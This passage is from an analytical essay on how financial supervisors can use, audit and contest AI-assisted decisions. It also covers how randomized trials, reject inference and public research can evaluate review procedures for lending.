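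This is the right limit, although examiners who keep the decision may still decide badly. An examiner who receives 120 drafted requests a day has four minutes for each, like the reviewer at the electrician's bank. If the FCA adopts the model, it should plant errors in the drafts and measure how many its examiners catch, as a bank should do with loan files. Mills says that the FCA's own use of AI should meet the standards it expects of firms.

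### Contesting a finding that AI helped to make

Even an accurate system will flag many sound firms if serious problems are rare. Suppose 100 of 5,000 firms have a serious problem, and the supervisor's AI flags 90 of them along with 5% of the other 4,900. It would then flag 245 sound firms, and only 27% of the flagged firms would have a serious problem. If examiners made every flagged firm pay for a $200,000 expert's report, the sound firms would pay $49 million. The AI would miss ten firms with serious problems, so examiners should also visit some firms it has not flagged.

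When the FCA wants to fine a firm, the firm can see the evidence against it, respond before the decision and take the case to an independent tribunal. Earlier steps, such as a demand for documents or an order to pay for an expert's report, don't come with the same right of appeal. AI is likely to influence these earlier steps most, because supervisors use it to choose which firms deserve attention.

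A simple procedure would cover most disputes. The supervisor would tell the firm that AI had contributed to the finding and show it the data and the main reasons. The firm could correct the data or offer another explanation. For example, a lender flagged for a sudden rise in refusals might show that it had stopped accepting applications through a website that attracted fraudsters. An examiner who had not seen the AI's conclusion would then make a new decision from the evidence.

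The supervisor should not reveal its exact formula, since a dishonest firm could use it to stay just below the threshold. Delay is another risk, so urgent action to protect customers should take effect while the firm contests it.

Individual challenges won't reveal whether the system is unfair to a whole group, such as small firms whose data arrive late, so someone outside the supervision team has to review the system itself. The authority's internal auditors could test it before launch and after each update, and Parliament's auditors or a supervisor from another country could repeat some of the tests. They should report how often the system flags sound firms and misses bad ones, with separate figures for large and small firms. At a minimum, the authority needs an inventory, logs and a named owner for its model, as it requires of banks.

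### Staff, pay and data

Few authorities could do all of this soon. Supervisors surveyed by Fernández and colleagues often cited a shortage of people who can build and maintain AI, and difficulty connecting it to old computer systems. Only about 18% of authorities had a clear AI strategy, compared with 42% of financial companies. Authorities in developing economies are further behind, with only 1.8% of supervisors there using AI widely.

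Public authorities struggle to hire skilled people because banks and AI companies can usually pay them more. The total cost need not be large. A team of 12 specialists at $400,000 each would cost $4.8 million a year, or $4,800 per firm if 1,000 firms shared the bill. The harder problem may be political, since an authority would have to pay some specialists more than their managers. Borrowing staff from banks is cheaper, but those staff should not examine their employer or its competitors. Small countries could share a team. IOSCO has set up a forum for regulators to exchange experience with supervisory technology, according to Disruption Banking.

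Expert staff could do little without data. Fernández and colleagues describe data as the main bottleneck, because supervisors generally lack the detailed, real-time information that firms have. Mills's plan would require firms to send structured data much more continuously, and small firms might need simpler systems and more time. Supervisors could start by collecting monthly error counts and a register of models from the largest firms. That would be enough to detect the faulty update at the 40 lenders. They would need live data only for markets where a crisis could develop within minutes.

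A central store of live trading and customer data would also be a valuable target for attackers. South Korea's financial regulator avoids part of this risk in its system for detecting phone scams. About 130 institutions help train a shared model through federated learning, in which each institution trains the model on its own data and shares what the model has learned instead of the customer records. Federated learning works for a known task such as recognising scams, but it is less suitable for investigating a new kind of failure, when examiners may need to see the records themselves.

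## Using public research to choose between designs

A supervisor with error counts from 40 lenders can see that one of them makes fewer mistakes, but can't tell whether its review procedure is the reason, because that lender may have applicants who are easier to assess. To find out which procedure works better, someone has to compare them on similar cases and publish the result, even if it is disappointing. In public research, central banks, regulators, universities and public institutes make such comparisons and let anyone examine their methods and results.

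### Why firms will not supply it

Banks test their own procedures, but outsiders rarely see the results. The test files contain customers' bank statements, so a bank can't share them with outsiders who want to check its conclusions. Failed tests are embarrassing and might interest a regulator, so banks have little reason to publish them. Suppose 40 banks each test a new review screen that makes no difference. By the usual statistical standard, about one of them will find an improvement by chance. If only that bank publishes, readers will see only the apparent success.

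Most of the benefit of a trial also goes to the rivals of the bank that pays for it. Suppose a proper trial costs $2 million and finds a procedure that saves a bank $200,000 a year. A bank that paid for the trial alone would need ten years to recover its money, while 39 competitors could read the paper and each save the same amount without paying. Together the 40 banks would save $8 million a year, and a levy of $50,000 on each would pay for the trial.

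### Matching the question to the method

| Question | Method | What it can settle | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do reviewers react to a new screen or a time limit? | Laboratory experiment | Whether the change alters people's choices when all else stays the same | Whether busy employees still react that way after eight months |
| Does an oversight rule reduce wrong decisions? | Field trial | The effect on real staff and customers at the firms taking part | The effect at firms that would never volunteer; very rare failures |
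| What happens to customers? | Supervisory data | How common an outcome is, and among whom | The cause, since firms with different controls differ in other ways too |
| What could happen in a crash? | Simulation | Whether a chain of events is possible, and on what assumptions | How likely it is |
| How do firms use AI? | Survey | What firms report about themselves | Whether their controls work |

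Laboratory experiments are a cheap way to discard bad designs. The FCA's test of credit explanations put no real applicants at risk, and it showed the weakness of notices that contain the exact rule. A field trial can then test the one or two designs that remain.

Researchers can't cause a market crash to study it, so they have to simulate one. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected, on behalf of the Bank of England, the Treasury Committee's criticism that the Bank was taking a wait-and-see approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is using scenario analysis and simulations, with a focus on herding. The Bank should publish its models along with its conclusions so that others can vary the assumptions.

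Surveys are the most common source and the easiest to read too much into. The 2026 survey by the Bank and the FCA was voluntary, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article about the results, reports that 80% of respondents had deployed agents and fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within a year. Only 24% said they understood their outside suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. A supervisor can use those last two figures to decide where to look, but they don't show whether anyone has been harmed.

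Surveys can't establish causes either. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 62% of the bigger spenders on AI reported higher profits from it, compared with 39% of the smaller spenders. But profitable firms have more money to spend on AI, and the Centre warns against treating such associations as causal.

Supervisory data could answer more questions if more authorities collected it. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdogs Struggle to Track Risks From Advanced AI in Finance* (2026) reports from the same survey that only 24% of authorities collect information on the industry's use of AI and 43% have no plans to start within two years.

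### A trial of two review procedures

Suppose researchers want to know whether showing reviewers an applicant's bank statements reduces wrong decisions from 3.0% to 2.4%. They assign files at random to the old screen or the new one. The number of decisions needed in each group, or arm, is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is 0.030 and *p*₂ is 0.024. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if the screens are equally good. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of this size if it exists. The answer is about 11,500 decisions per arm.

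That formula treats every decision as independent, but one careless reviewer can make many of the errors. If each reviewer uses only one screen, 200 decisions by one person provide less information than one decision each by 200 people. The intra-reviewer correlation, ρ, measures how much one person's decisions resemble each other. With *m* cases per reviewer, researchers must multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For 200 cases per reviewer and a correlation of 0.01, the multiplier is 2.99, so the trial needs about 34,000 decisions per arm, from about 170 reviewers.

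Even if each reviewer handled 1,400 files, roughly a month's work, the trial would still need over 120 reviewers per arm, and adding more files could not bring that below about 115. A lender that makes 10,000 decisions a month employs about seven reviewers. If each reviewer handled 200 files, the trial would need nearly 50 such lenders, which is a strong argument for a public body to organise it.

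A single lender could run a cheaper trial in which every reviewer uses both screens and software chooses one at random for each file. Each reviewer's habits, such as carelessness, would affect both screens, so most of the differences between people would cancel out and the lender would need little more than 11,500 decisions per screen. It could finish in under three months. But reviewers who learn from the new screen to look for a second account may start asking about one when they use the old screen, which would hide part of the new screen's benefit. The trial would also cover only seven reviewers at one bank, so its result might not apply elsewhere.

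Either way, researchers have to know which decisions were wrong. Planted files have known answers. Real refusals usually don't.

### The outcomes nobody sees

The electrician's bank refused her a loan, so it will never learn whether she would have repaid it. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a paper on judges' bail decisions, named this difficulty, in which earlier human decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

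D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem while advising a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when loan officers approved a loan that the model would have refused, but there were no such records when the officers refused a loan that the model would have approved.

Testing a model only on approved applicants can make it look much better than it is. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which such tests also misstated how fairly models treat applicants as a whole.

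A lender can measure the gap by approving some applications at random. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, used data from Monedo, a company that had done this with 1,967 applications for small loans in Spain. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of those it had approved in the normal way. The gap is real, but Monedo's selection of applicants can't explain all of it. Monedo had accepted about 69% of applicants in the rest of the data, so even if everyone it rejected had defaulted, the overall rate would have been only 58%. The random sample must also differ in some other way, perhaps in its timing.

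Kozodoi and colleagues found that a model improved only modestly when its training data included guesses about how rejected applicants would have behaved. Correcting the estimate of the model's accuracy helped more, and using the corrected estimate to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

Lenders can also learn from differences between reviewers if they assign files at random. Suppose a strict reviewer approves 60 of every 100 applicants and three default, while a lenient one approves 70 and five default. If the lenient reviewer approves everyone the strict one would, the ten extra borrowers account for two extra defaults, a default rate of 20%. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea and tests it on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes, hiding some of those outcomes from the method. Lenders cannot use this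 approach to learn about people whom every reviewer refuses.

Later credit records can also partly show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. If a different lender finances the electrician's van, a credit agency will know two years later whether she kept up the payments. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that buying such records is unrealistic for some lenders. The records also describe a different loan, probably a more expensive one, and leave out people who could not borrow anywhere.

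A trial that compares two procedures can avoid much of this problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) prove in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that random assignment reveals the difference in errors between two procedures, even when the number of errors under each is unknown.

| | Procedure A | Procedure B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 6,000 | 6,300 |
| Defaulted | 360 | 390 |
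| Repaid | 5,640 | 5,910 |

Because the groups were formed at random, each contains about the same number of people who would repay. Procedure B approved 270 more of them, so it must have wrongly refused about 270 fewer. It also made 30 more bad loans. A bank that compared only default rates would prefer A, because its rate was 6.0% and B's was 6.2%. But if a repaid loan earns $900 and a default loses $6,600, B earns the bank $45,000 more. D'Amour points out that bad loans mostly hurt the lender while wrongful refusals mostly hurt the applicant, which is a good reason not to let the lender alone decide how to weigh them.

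The method assumes that the procedure affects repayment only through the decision to lend. It would fail if reviewers under B also persuaded people to borrow less.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed a trial in Wisconsin in which a judge deciding on bail saw a computer's risk assessment in about half of roughly 1,900 cases, chosen at random. The assessments did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Loan reviewers could take part in the same kind of trial, since a person would still make every decision.

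The trial can't measure exactly how an AI would do alone. If the AI would have approved 400 people whom the reviewers refused, it might have made anywhere from 400 fewer errors on those files to 400 more than the reviewers did. The lender could narrow that range only by lending to some of those people.

### Experimenting on applicants

Lending at random to people who would normally be refused can help them, but it can also leave some of them with debts they can't pay. In *Expanding Credit Access*, a South African lender encouraged its loan officers to approve randomly chosen applicants whom it had narrowly rejected. The loans cost 200% a year, yet the trial found significant net benefits for borrowers across a wide range of outcomes. A similar experiment with small businesses in Manila, reported in *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2010), did not support the usual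 claim that such credit raises profits, business size and household spending. A lender therefore can't justify lending at random by assuming that more credit is good for people.

To limit the damage, the electrician's bank could hold the lottery among applicants just above its 12% limit, say up to 15%, cap the loans at $3,000 and check that each person can afford the payments. It should never randomly refuse anyone who would otherwise have got a loan. An ethics committee outside the bank should approve the plan and be able to stop it. The bank can write off defaulters' debts, but announcing this in advance would give people a reason not to repay and spoil the measurement.

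Comparing two lawful review procedures is much easier to defend because every applicant gets a review and keeps the right to challenge the result. Banks already change their screens and targets, usually for everyone at once, which exposes applicants to the same risk without anyone learning whether the change helped.

### Giving researchers access

| Route | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
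| Secure data room | Following real applicants over time | Slow approval, and somebody chooses who gets in |
| Synthetic data | Developing methods and sharing code | Contains only patterns that its makers captured |
| Regulator-run trial | Comparing designs at several firms | Firms volunteer, and failures may stay private |
| Published incident file | Learning how a failure unfolded | No count of how often the same arrangement worked |
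| Public-private forum | Choosing questions and spotting new problems | Opinions from invited members, with little data to check |

In a secure data room, researchers run their code on the records and staff check that the results contain no personal data. Researchers can also get access through private agreements with banks. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) used loan applications from the Australian bank CommBank, including credit scores, incomes and defaults. But a bank that grants access case by case can turn down anyone likely to embarrass it, so an authority should run the data room and decide who can use it.

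Synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones, are safe to share but unsuitable for finding the electrician's problem. If the software that generates them were trained on her bank's files, it would not produce any applicants with a second account.

The American order against Knight Capital and the British notices against Citigroup contain more practical detail about failed controls than most surveys. But such incident files exist because regulators punished the firms, so they omit near misses and failures that nobody investigated.

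The Bank of England and the FCA run a forum called the AI Consortium. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) list 20 members at the June meeting, including 17 from companies or a trade association and one from a research institute. Two university members sent apologies, and no consumer organisation appears on the list. Members spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what was said but not who said it. This encourages candour, but readers can't tell whether a member who doubted human review had evidence or a product to sell.

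The Consortium was still useful. Its members also saw the need to compare errors and test for contagion across firms, and they suggested more standardized reporting of AI incidents. A supervisor could test these ideas with data that the Consortium doesn't have.

### Independence and delay

Companies often pay for research or employ the researchers because the companies own the data. Three of the five researchers behind *Fighting Sampling Bias* worked at Monedo when they did the study. Without such a connection, the random sample might never have reached the public. But a lender is more likely to support work on raising its profits than work on how many people it wrongly refuses. A reader can't detect this bias in what gets studied by checking a study's calculations.

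Researchers can protect themselves by registering their question and analysis before they see any data, and by signing contracts that let them publish whatever they find. A second team should have access to the same records. Public funding doesn't remove every conflict of interest, since a regulator may dislike a study that finds its own rule useless. The Cambridge survey had support from Britain's foreign ministry, and its partners, including the International Monetary Fund and the Bank for International Settlements, never saw the raw answers. This protected the firms' confidentiality but left the partners unable to check the analysis.

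Delay is harder to fix. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance collected answers from October 2025 to January 2026 and published them quickly, in April. But by then Anthropic had announced Mythos, which might have changed how firms answered the questions on cyber risk. Trials take longer than surveys. Researchers described the Wisconsin experiment in 2020, and the analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues appeared in 2024.

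A study of how well reviewers check one language model may come out after the supplier has withdrawn that model. People's responses to closing targets, four-minute limits and missing information change much more slowly, so research on them should stay useful for longer. A public body could also run a permanent trial and swap in new models as they arrive, so that it wouldn't have to recruit the banks again each time.

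### When studies meet rules

The best example of a trial that changed a financial rule did not involve AI. American rules had long restricted short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back cheaper) while a share's price was falling. In 2005 the SEC suspended the restriction for about a third of the 3,000 large companies in a share index and kept it for the rest. Economists compared the two groups and found little evidence that the restriction was still needed, and the SEC abolished it in 2007.

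After the financial crisis, in 2010, the SEC brought back a narrower restriction that applies once a share has fallen 10% in a day. The trial was good, but it ran in fairly calm markets and could not show what would happen in a panic.

EU legislators adopted Article 14 of the AI Act, the rule on human oversight, a year before the European Commission's own researchers published the full results of their experiment with bankers. The article warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on AI output, but the bankers lost money mainly by ignoring good advice. One experiment with an artificial lending game is not enough to justify rewriting a law, but the Act still does not require anyone to measure which errors overseers catch.

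Guidance can incorporate results faster. The FCA used two testing schemes, AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox, for its October examples, but outsiders can't check how the examples relate to the trials without the trial results.

### Writing the test into the rule

A supervisor can write into a rule what evidence would justify keeping it. Suppose a supervisor requires lenders to show reviewers which accounts the model used, expecting this to reduce wrong decisions from 3.0% to 2.4%. The rule sets a review date three years ahead, and before then an outside institute runs the larger trial, with 34,000 decisions per arm. The trial's margin of error is about 0.42 percentage points, smaller than the expected drop of 0.6 points, so the supervisor can specify in advance what will happen to the rule after each possible result.

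| Measured fall in wrong decisions | What it means | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.42 points | Chance is an unlikely explanation | It stays |
| 0.18 to 0.42 points | The screen might do nothing or might meet the target | It continues for a year while the trial grows |
| Less than 0.18 points | The expected fall of 0.6 points is unlikely | It lapses |

The target should depend on what the new screen costs. If it is almost free, a fall of 0.2 points may be worth having, but the supervisor would need a much larger trial to detect it.

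The supervisor could produce the comparison by staggering the start and choosing by lottery which reviewers get the screen first. The others would get it later unless the trial failed. Lenders might take unusual care during the trial, so the institute should plant its own test files and keep a few in circulation afterwards.

The rule must also state what happens if nobody completes the trial. Lenders that dislike the rule could end it by supplying their data late if it expired on a fixed date, so it should stay in force until they supply the data. A review date alone is weaker. For example, the EU's AI Act, as adopted, requires the Commission to reconsider the list of high-risk uses every year, but it specifies no measured result for adding or removing a use.

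Supervisors should adopt some rules without waiting to compare outcomes. For example, they shouldn't let half the trading firms operate without a kill switch to see how many suffer losses like Knight Capital's. For such rules, the stated test can be a drill. Four times a year, without warning, an examiner would ask the staff on duty to stop a system running in a test environment and time how long they take to cancel the last order.
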